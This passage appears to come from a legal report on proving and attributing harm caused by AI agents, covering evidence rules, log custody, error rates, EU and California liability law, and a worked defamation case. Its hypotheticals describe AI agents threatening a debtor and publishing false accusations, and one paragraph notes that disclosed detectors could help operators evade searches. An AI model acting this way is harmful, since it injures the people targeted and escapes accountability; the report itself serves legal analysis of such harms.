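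On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", while the old one covered anything "machine-generated". It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The new draft would need another round of public comment, which the committee has not yet requested.

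Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away at the earliest. LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, reports in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

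The draft is still a good guide to the questions a careful judge might ask. Its explanatory note suggests checking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its records are good enough to reproduce or audit the result, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer, although studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

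Canary searches could make access awkward, because the firm's lawyer would need to know the secret habits to challenge a match. Revealing one draw does little damage, since the next case would use another, but revealing the full list and the detector would help other operators evade future searches. A court might therefore let only the firm's lawyers and experts see the list and detector.

### Logs and chain of custody

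A party that offers a log as evidence must also show that it is genuine. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party says it is. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the output of an electronic process in writing, so the hosting company doesn't have to send an employee to every trial.

Furman's report stresses that such a certificate covers authenticity, not reliability. The hosting company could certify that a printout came from its habit detector even if the detector had picked the wrong customer. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction because it lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a suggestion to abolish that provision and a warning that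 this could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, should cause Marta little trouble. She would present the threats to show that the agent made them, not to prove that she owed money. The employee's instruction to "be persistent" would probably count as the firm's own statement, which an opponent can generally use against it.

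Either side might claim that the other had used AI to invent evidence. The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for such disputes and is holding it in reserve. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party relying on the item would then have to show it was more likely than not genuine, a higher standard than usual. So far few judges have needed such a rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

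A chain of custody is a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found little work on how to keep this record when AI evidence passes between organisations, and no standard way for a provider to hand evidence over. They expect findings to be hardest to get admitted as evidence when they come from people who had access only to inputs and outputs.

The hosting company could avoid many arguments by copying Marta's session as soon as it found the session, recording the model version and who made the copy, and calculating a hash. It could give the abuse team the hash immediately and keep the text until a court ordered its release. If the text still matched the hash six months later, the firm could not plausibly say that somebody had edited it since, but it could still say that the log had been wrong from the start.

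British courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and they convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices based on Horizon, a faulty accounting system. The defendants had little chance of finding the faults, because the Post Office and its supplier controlled the system. An operator accused on the basis of a provider's log would have similar difficulty finding faults in it.

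### Error rates and standards of proof

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers often describe as a probability above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to put a number on it.

A low false-match rate does not by itself meet the civil or criminal standard of proof. A single habit match with a false-match rate of 0.20% may be right only about 4% of the time, so a prosecutor who told the jury that the chance of a mistake was one in 500 would badly mislead them. An ideal double match, which would be right 94% of the time, would be enough for a civil court, but a criminal court should want more evidence.

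Courts and regulators would usually have more evidence than the match itself. If the session contains all fourteen threats to Marta, they can rely on that text whatever the error rate of the search that found it, just as a court can convict a burglar based on the stolen goods rather than the anonymous tip that led police to them. The error rate matters much more if the provider has deleted the text and can report only that its software found a match.

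The error rates of some methods are unknown. If a company tests a model-fingerprinting tool on 150 texts from other models and the tool makes no false matches, the true false-match rate could still be about 2%, because after n tests without an error, the upper end of the 95% confidence range is about 3 ÷ n. To support a claim of one error in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 error-free tests on texts similar to the one in the case.

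Uncertainty also compounds when a case depends on several questions. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the firm's agent threatened Marta, and 70% likely that the firm's carelessness caused the threat. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49%. American juries generally decide each element separately, so Marta could win even though her whole account is slightly more likely to be false than true. Somewhat better evidence on either point would raise the chance that both are true above 50%.

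### Rules that help when the evidence is incomplete

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new EU rules on defective products, including software, that reduce how much a claimant has to prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

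Two parts of the directive make this easier:

- A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and other people's interests. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If a claimant faces excessive difficulty because the technology is complex, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of them the claimant could not fully prove.

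The court also presumes causation once a claimant shows that the product is defective and that the defect typically causes that kind of damage. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

These rules could let someone sue the manufacturer of an agent without learning who was running it. The manufacturer remains liable even if a third party also contributed to the damage. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it identifies one, or its own supplier, within one month. The usual three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, whom to sue, though a claim normally expires after ten years.

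Under the directive, Marta still has to find a defendant and sue before she can ask for disclosure. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it might not cover the open-weight model. The firm might count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use.

Marta would also need to have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers: death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Fear over one weekend would probably not qualify, but a diagnosed anxiety disorder might. Money lost through an agent's bad decision is not covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

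A second European law, the AI liability directive, would have helped with claims based on fault through a rebuttable presumption of causation. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for its return in a debate on 22 October 2026, while a leading centre-right member answered that the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development too. That would fill a gap, since the product rules were not available against OpenAI to Hugging Face, which is a company and not a natural person, and the main model was still in an internal test.

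Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, to a national authority. The normal deadline is 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and widespread disruption. The company must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or thinks one reasonably likely, so it cannot wait for a complete forensic account. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authority before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry.

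The report goes to the authority, not the victim, and a supplier that never hears of an incident cannot report it. The duty will also have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, and even then it would not cover the debt-collection firm's agent. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which lawyers usually call AB 316, leaves other defences open, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* compares the banned argument to Air Canada's failed claim that its chatbot was a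 separate legal entity.

Once a claimant has identified an operator, AB 316 narrows the dispute to what the operator did and could have foreseen. It does not help the claimant identify the operator.

### A defamation claim, followed both ways

Suppose an AI agent publishes a blog post under an invented name, falsely accusing Ruth, a bookkeeper in California, of stealing from her clients. Two clients leave. Federal law generally protects the blog's host, an American company, from liability for its users' posts, so Ruth needs to find the agent's operator.

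The first route is hypothetical because California has no register of agents. It assumes there is one, along with a law that requires agents to sign their posts and the host to keep the signatures. Ruth saves the page, and the host confirms that the signature is valid. If the register is public, she has a name within minutes. If it is closed, she sends the registrar the post with evidence that the post is false, and waits. Once she has the name, she writes to the operator, who may admit running the agent or say that somebody stole the signing key. This route fails immediately if the post is unsigned, and later if the name turns out to belong to someone who sold their identity.

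The second route uses existing law. Ruth sues "Doe 1", a placeholder for the unknown author. She must sue within a year of publication, but can substitute the real name when she learns it. She asks the court for permission to send subpoenas, which are orders to produce evidence, before the complaint is served on the author. Because anonymous speech has constitutional protection, California courts require some evidence for each part of the libel claim before they let a claimant unmask the speaker. The host normally warns the author, who can anonymously ask the court to block the subpoena.

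If the author does not lead to the person responsible, the host can be subpoenaed and hands over an email address and the internet addresses used to log in. A second subpoena, to the internet or cloud company behind those addresses, may produce a customer's name, which could be enough to trace an agent running on a rented server.

A subpoena to the model provider could show whether an AI wrote the post and on whose account. Ruth doesn't know which provider to ask, so she may have to try several. Each could search sessions from shortly before publication for sentences from the post, since very few people could have had its exact words by then. Later sessions would be less useful because anyone might paste the published post into a chatbot.

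The provider might refuse to hand over the session itself. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prevents many communications services from giving private litigants the content of users' messages, though the services can disclose who holds an account. It is unclear how far the law covers AI providers. Once Ruth has a named defendant, she can demand the defendant's own copy of the session.

The times in this table are rough guesses for a case in which nobody fights hard.

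| Step | Time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Register** | | |
| Save the post and check its signature | Same day | No signature |
| Obtain the name | Minutes to 4 weeks | Old entry, false name, or a registrar that refuses |
| Get the operator's answer | 2 to 4 weeks | The operator blames a thief or does not reply |
| **Lawsuit against "Doe 1"** | | |
| File the complaint | 1 to 2 weeks | Ruth cannot afford a lawyer |
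| Get permission for subpoenas | 2 to 8 weeks | Too little evidence of libel |
| Get the host's records | 3 to 8 weeks | A throwaway email address, or a successful objection |
| Get the internet or cloud company's records | 4 to 8 weeks | The trail ends at a service that hides its users' addresses |
| Get the model provider's records | 4 to 8 weeks | Wrong provider, deleted logs or a self-hosted model |

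Tracing the post through the register takes about two to eight weeks, while a lawsuit takes 14 to 34 weeks if Ruth sends the subpoenas one after another. Writing to the model providers at the same time as the host cuts the lawsuit to between 10 and 26 weeks. Even then, her first subpoena goes out three weeks after she starts at the earliest, so a log kept for 30 days survives only if she notices the post quickly and the court acts quickly. She can ask providers on the first day to preserve their records, but a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena or an order.

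The second route is much slower when the provider is abroad. An American subpoena may not bind a company with no presence in the United States, so Ruth would have to ask a foreign court for help, often under the Hague Evidence Convention. This can take many months, and some countries limit the documents they will produce for American lawsuits. European claimants can get evidence from American providers more easily, because a federal law lets US courts order them to produce it for foreign cases.

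Requiring foreign operators to name a local representative in the register could avoid some of this delay. EU product law encourages such appointments by making importers liable. But an operator who wanted to defame Ruth from abroad would probably not appoint one.

With either route, Ruth still has to prove that the operator's agent published the post, that the accusation is false and, because she is a private person, that the operator was at least negligent. Suppose the operator had told the agent to "expose dishonest bookkeepers" and never read what it wrote. AB 316 stops the operator from arguing that the agent acted by itself. The operator could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a false accusation, and Ruth would cite the instruction in reply, if a log of it survived. In Europe, the new product rules would not help her get compensation for the lost clients, because they do not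 cover damage to reputation. She would depend on national defamation law.
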